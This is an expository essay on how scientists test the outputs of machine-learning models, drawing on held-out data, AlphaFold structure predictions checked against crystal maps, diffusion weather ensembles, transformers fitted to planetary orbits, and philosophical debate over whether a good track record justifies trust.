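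Testing on withheld data, known more generally as cross-validation, is the standard way to assess machine-learning systems. Keevers, in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, accepts that it reduces overfitting but argues that it depends on assumptions people often overlook. One is that the withheld data resemble the cases in which people will use the system. A random tenth of a scan has the same patient, scanner and calibration as the other nine tenths, so testing on it gives little evidence of how the system will perform when any of these changes.

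### Using up the test

Held-out data also lose their value when people use them repeatedly to make decisions. Suppose each wrong version of a system has a 5% chance of passing a held-out check by luck, and engineers try 20 wrong versions. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The engineers may then keep that version and report that it passed. They have used the held-out values to select the output, even though they never trained a network on them.

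The free R value is open to this danger because crystallographers use it for more than a final check. Fabiola and colleagues note that crystallographers also use it to compare refinement strategies and decide how strongly to enforce known chemistry. A few such decisions are unlikely to do much harm when the test set contains thousands of reflections, but with many decisions or a small test set, the crystallographer gradually fits the free R value itself.

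The safest course is to keep one held-out set for making choices and another for a single test at the end, though this leaves even less data for fitting the model. In a 2009 mailing-list discussion, *Does PHENIX exclude Rfree reflections in maps?* (Adams, 2009), Joe Krahn proposed a way to measure how much using a test set compromises its independence. He would split a 10% test set into two halves, leave one untouched, and use the second for tasks other than refinement. If the second half began to fit the model better than the untouched half, it would no longer be an independent test.

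## Does the answer change for protein structures, forecasts and physical laws?

An MRI network receives measurements of the patient, so its image may fit them without having passed any real test. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, starts from a protein's sequence, the order of the amino acids in its chain, and receives no measurements of the shape it predicts. If crystallographers later study the protein with X-rays, every reading they take is a held-out measurement that the prediction could fail to match.

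### Protein predictions and crystal maps

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions for 102 proteins with electron density maps, which show where the atoms in a crystal are. The structures came from the six months up to May 2022, after AlphaFold's publication. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, where 1 means perfect agreement. The models that the original crystallographers deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, averaged 0.86.

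The archived models had an advantage because crystallographers had fitted them to the same X-ray data. But the maps should have favoured AlphaFold, because Terwilliger and colleagues had calculated them using its predictions and without the archived models. Some of the mismatch came from gradual distortion, which keeps neighbouring atoms in the right relative positions but shifts distant parts of the protein relative to each other. Correcting for this raised the predictions' average to 0.67.

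A mismatch doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong about the protein in general, because proteins are flexible and their shape depends partly on their surroundings, including their neighbours in the crystal. To estimate this effect, the researchers also compared 926 pairs of structures in which the same protein had formed two different kinds of crystal. Distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-millionths of a millimetre.

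| | AlphaFold and the archived model | The same protein in two crystals |
|---|---|---|
| Median difference between backbones | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| Side chains in a clearly different position | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains incompatible with the map | 7% | 2% |

The crystal surroundings therefore probably explain only part of AlphaFold's error.

Side chains are the groups of atoms that branch off a protein's backbone. The researchers tested them separately by attaching each predicted side chain to the archived backbone. They counted a side chain as incompatible if it was more than 1.5 Å from the archived position and had less than a 1% chance of fitting the map equally well. In one case, the map had an average value of 2.8 at the archived atoms and 0.1 at the predicted ones, with an uncertainty of about 0.8. A local test like this can find an error that would hardly change the correlation for the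 whole protein. The errors also affected parts that matter to biologists, including 53 of the 733 amino acids that the original publications discussed by name.

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Where the score was above 90, the median error in the backbone was 0.6 Å, but about 10% of the atoms were off by more than 2 Å. Below 70, the median error was 3.5 Å and 77% of the atoms were off by more than 2 Å. The score is useful, but even a very high one doesn't guarantee a correct position. The sample was easier than average, since 86% of its amino acids scored above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins.

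Chemical plausibility would have been a poor substitute for the X-ray data. The predictions had slightly more normal backbone angles than the archived models, and only 0.2% of their side chains had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5% in the archived models. Someone judging by geometry alone might have preferred the predictions, even though they fitted the X-ray maps much less well.

### When the prediction helps to make the map

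Crystallographers also need the phases of the diffracted beams to calculate a map, but the detector doesn't record them. In molecular replacement, they take starting phases from a similar structure. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, a review of tests of the system, Terwilliger and colleagues tried this method with AlphaFold predictions for 215 crystals and succeeded with 208. These successes are further evidence for the predictions, because the method usually needs a starting structure within about 1.5 Å of the real one.

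*Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes software that repeatedly predicts a structure and rebuilds it to fit the X-ray data, so the prediction is no longer independent of the data. The final structure will usually fit much better than the first prediction, but the software adjusted it to fit. The free R value, which is calculated from withheld reflections, is therefore a better test than the overall agreement.

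In electron microscopy, the experimental map can depend more strongly on the prediction. The microscope takes very noisy pictures of many copies of a molecule, and software has to find the copies before it can combine them into a map. *Improved cryo-EM reconstruction of sub-50 kDa complexes using 2D template matching* describes using a structure predicted by AlphaFold 3 as the template for this search. The software may also select patches of noise that resemble the template, and combining them can make the map look like the prediction.

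Omitting part of the template partly restores the test. The researchers deleted one amino acid from the template and found weak, broken density in the resulting gap in the map, consistent with the side chain's position in an X-ray structure. Since the template contained nothing at that position, the density is evidence from the microscope. Repeating this for every amino acid would take a lot of computing.

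Researchers can also remove details for which they have no evidence. *Structural basis for EtfD-mediated coupling of β-oxidation and the respiratory chain* describes how a team placed an AlphaFold prediction of a bacterial protein in a microscope map, adjusted it, and cut off the side chains for which the map showed no density.

### Structure where the protein has none

Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape and change with their surroundings. AlphaFold 3 uses a diffusion model, and its developers warned that it "may invent plausible-looking structure even in unstructured regions". This is one of the two main cases in Rathkopf's *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2026), a philosophical study of generative models in science.

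A crystal map can provide evidence against such an invention. A compact, rigid fold should produce clear density, so an empty region in the map suggests that the protein has no such fold there, at least in that crystal. But the empty region doesn't show which shapes the protein does take. Most of the 200 million sequences with published AlphaFold predictions have no map.

The developers therefore used what biologists already know about disordered proteins. They added training examples from an older system that represents disordered regions as long, loose loops. This greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. AlphaFold 3 also generates many candidate structures and ranks them. The ranking combines error estimates from part of the network with a penalty for overlapping atoms and a bonus for regions exposed to water, as disordered regions tend to be. On separate test data, the ranking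 selected more accurate structures as the number of candidates increased.

### Scoring a forecast that cannot be refuted

Weather forecasts can also be checked against later observations, but many of them give probabilities, which a single outcome cannot refute. Small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly, so forecasting centres run an ensemble, a set of simulations that start from slightly different conditions. Each simulation takes so much computing that an ensemble is usually limited to between 10 and 50 of them. *Generative emulation of weather forecast ensembles with diffusion models* (Li, Carver and colleagues, 2024) describes SEEDS, a Google Research system that typically generates 512 new weather maps from two of the 31 simulations in the US ensemble.

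Suppose it rains in 30% of the maps for a given day. That forecast is compatible with both rain and dry weather. As *EnScale* (2025) points out, each forecast has only one observed outcome, so researchers have to average over many forecasts. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On a rainy day, a forecast of 30% scores 0.49 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16, so the 60% forecast looks better. But if it rains on 30 of 100 such days, the 30% forecast has the better average score, 0.21 compared with 0.30.

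Researchers also check where the observed value ranks among the ensemble's members. If the ensemble is reliable, the observation should take each rank equally often, for the same reason that a comparable new object is equally likely to take any rank in conformal prediction.

Li and colleagues scored SEEDS on all of 2022. A version trained only to imitate the US ensemble was slightly less accurate overall than the full ensemble, but slightly better at forecasting extreme values. A second version, which also learned from past weather, was more reliable and clearly better at forecasting temperatures near the ground. According to *Understanding machine learning weather prediction by designing a cost-efficient model*, a later diffusion model, GenCast, beat the European centre's 50-member ensemble on more than 96% of the quantities tested.

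SEEDS was evaluated against ERA5 rather than raw observations. ERA5 is a reanalysis, which combines observations with a numerical model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere, and it relies heavily on that model where observations are sparse. The second version of SEEDS had also trained on ERA5 data, so an error it shared with ERA5 would not necessarily lower its score.

A single event proves little about a probabilistic forecast, as one of Li and colleagues' examples shows. A week before a hot night in Lisbon in July 2022, none of the 31 US simulations reached the temperature later given in ERA5. Very large ensembles from SEEDS covered the event much better, which is useful to anyone preparing for a heatwave. But the miss doesn't show that the US forecast was wrong, because the ensemble implied a probability below 1%, not zero, and unlikely events sometimes happen. It takes many such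 forecasts to show which probabilities were right.

### One map in an ensemble

Even an excellent average score doesn't verify each map. Rathkopf explains that a warm layer of air has to be thicker than a cold one to produce the same drop in pressure. A generated map could show a temperature and a thickness that are each normal but cannot occur together, and it would then be wrong whatever the weather turned out to be. Rathkopf reports that Li and colleagues made a few checks on individual maps but acknowledge that they cannot rule out such errors.

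He argues that the ensemble limits the harm, because each map is only one of 512, provided that false maps are neither too common nor too similar. This works well for ordinary weather. If 30% of the maps show rain, five false ones change the result by at most one percentage point. But an event with a probability of 1% appears in only about five of the 512 maps, so five false storms would roughly double its forecast probability. Estimating the risk of rare events is a main reason for building large ensembles, so their scores on extremes matter more than their average scores.

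Some forecast errors can be detected before the weather arrives. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), a paper on making ensembles from existing learned models, supplements the usual scores with checks on two physical relations, one between temperature and water vapour and the other between wind and pressure. A map that passes may be physically possible and still show the wrong weather. A map can also score well without being realistic. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) warns that evaluations can reward smooth maps over ones that resemble physically simulated weather. A smooth map can reduce the average error, just as the midpoint (5, 2.5) reduces the worst error in the toy example, without resembling weather that would really occur.

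### Accurate orbits and the wrong force

When the desired output is a physical law, even nearly perfect predictions may not be enough to determine it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

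They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², which gives the force between a sun and a planet from their masses and the distance r between them. They trained it further on examples of forces and asked it to predict others. A program searched for the formula that best described these predictions in each of five random samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all wrong, and three of them did not include distance at all. One was

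F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in every sample.

Different laws can fit the same path, most simply because the path may cover too few distances. Suppose a planet moves in a circle at distance 1 from the sun and takes one year. Its orbit determines the acceleration towards the sun at that distance but not at any other. The acceleration could fall with the square of the distance, fall with its cube, or stay constant. A second planet circling at distance 4 would distinguish these laws, because its orbit would take 8, 16 or 2 years respectively.

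Vafa and colleagues largely avoided that ambiguity because their training data covered many distances, but another one remained. A planet's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass, so its mass cancels, leaving Gm₁/r², where m₁ is the sun's mass. A heavy planet and a light one therefore follow almost the same path, as long as the sun hardly moves and the planets do not pull on each other, which they did not in these simulations. The orbits contain enough information to predict a planet's acceleration, but hardly any about its mass, which is needed to calculate the force. This made the force test harder for the network than for the comparison system. It does not explain formulas that leave out distance, because the orbits do show how acceleration depends on distance.

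A network can also predict an orbit without calculating a force. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. With enough earlier positions, one can fit an ellipse and continue along it. Newton's approach needs only the last two positions. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × current − previous − GM(Δt)² × current/r³

where M is the sun's mass and the sun is at the origin.

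In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) produced both kinds of predictor by changing how many earlier positions a transformer could use. They looked inside each network for quantities that a linear formula could recover.

| Earlier positions available | Recovery of the forces (R²) | Recovery of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

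The network given the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many positions reduces the effect of noise. Selecting for the smallest prediction error would therefore have favoured the network that fitted an ellipse over the one that computed the force.

Liu and colleagues also attribute part of the earlier failure to Vafa and colleagues' choice to divide each position coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly, which would make any calculation with distances difficult. So the wrong force laws are partly a result of that design and are not evidence that transformers in general cannot represent Newton's law.

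The evidence for the two kinds of network is also indirect. A network may not use the force to make its predictions, even if a researcher can recover it from the network's internal values. A stronger test would add a second star, because the old ellipse would give the wrong path while Newton's law would still apply. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that calculates forces would handle unfamiliar situations better.

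Accuracy on new orbits is strong evidence that a model can predict the next position of a planet in a similar system, but much weaker evidence about the force, however precise the predictions are. What philosophers call the underdetermination of theory by evidence is a practical problem here, because the two rival accounts both predict well and anyone can build them.

### Does a good record justify trust in the next output?

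Protein predictions and weather forecasts both have records of past success. Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, holds that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this theory to computers and called their version computational reliabilism. In their view, a reliable computation can justify belief in its result even if nobody can follow how the computation works. According to Rathkopf, the signs of reliability in this position include benchmark tests, measures of calibration and the standards of the scientific community.

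Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that a record of accurate results is not enough by itself. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on the test data but behave very differently in practice, and nobody can examine their reasoning to find out which will keep working. Many real quantities also take extreme values fairly often, so even a large test set may miss important cases.

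A simple calculation supports him. A system that passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%, because a system with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time. Across 200 million outputs, that rate would mean about 600,000 failures, assuming the new cases resemble the tested ones. Terwilliger and colleagues also found that AlphaFold makes far more very large errors than a Gaussian distribution would produce, so its median error is a poor guide to its worst ones.

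The objection shows that success need not extend to new cases, but sometimes it does. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that learned systems have an advantage in forecasting record-breaking heat, which by definition exceeds previous local extremes. For judging heatwave forecasts, such a test is more useful than testing on many more ordinary days.

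Ramón Alvarado raises another problem for computational reliabilism. He argues that rigorous uses require people to know how and why a system fails, and that they usually cannot trace a neural network's error to a particular step. Rathkopf replies that they don't need to if they judge the whole workflow rather than the network alone. On his account, the workflow can be reliable even if AlphaFold 3 produces false structures, as long as the ranking removes enough of them and users can spot others from their confidence scores. Scientists need to know when errors tend to occur and understand proteins well enough to recognise them.

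An unreliable component can therefore be part of a reliable procedure. Past success can also justify more than Duede's objection suggests, because meteorologists know a good deal about which conditions affect a forecast and can judge whether new conditions resemble the old ones. But a filter based on existing knowledge removes mainly the errors that conflict with that knowledge. Many of the wrong positions Terwilliger and colleagues found had very high confidence scores, and the predictions had excellent geometry. Rathkopf accepts that a reliable workflow may be impossible where scientists do not yet know enough about the subject.

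In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) proposes a way to use neural networks without first establishing that they are reliable. A network can suggest where to look, and scientists can then justify the result by other means. In one of his examples, mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, which suggested that the properties were connected. The mathematicians' first conjecture about the connection was false, but they corrected it and proved a theorem, and the validity of the proof doesn't depend on how the network worked or how often it was wrong.

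Terwilliger and colleagues similarly recommend treating AlphaFold's protein predictions as very useful hypotheses and confirming important details by experiment. Such an experiment also meets Mayo's requirement for a severe test, because it could easily contradict a wrong prediction.

Rathkopf objects that discovery and justification are harder to separate than Duede's account implies, since scientists already consider a system's reliability when they decide which of its suggestions to pursue. Another objection is that users cannot always test an output before relying on it. People have to decide whether to evacuate a coast before the storm arrives, and nobody will crystallise 200 million proteins. Users then have to rely on the workflow's track record, which gives an error rate for a group of outputs. They may know that about one in ten of the high-confidence backbone atoms in a sample was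 more than 2 Å out of place, but they would need an experiment on a new protein to find out which of its atoms are wrong.
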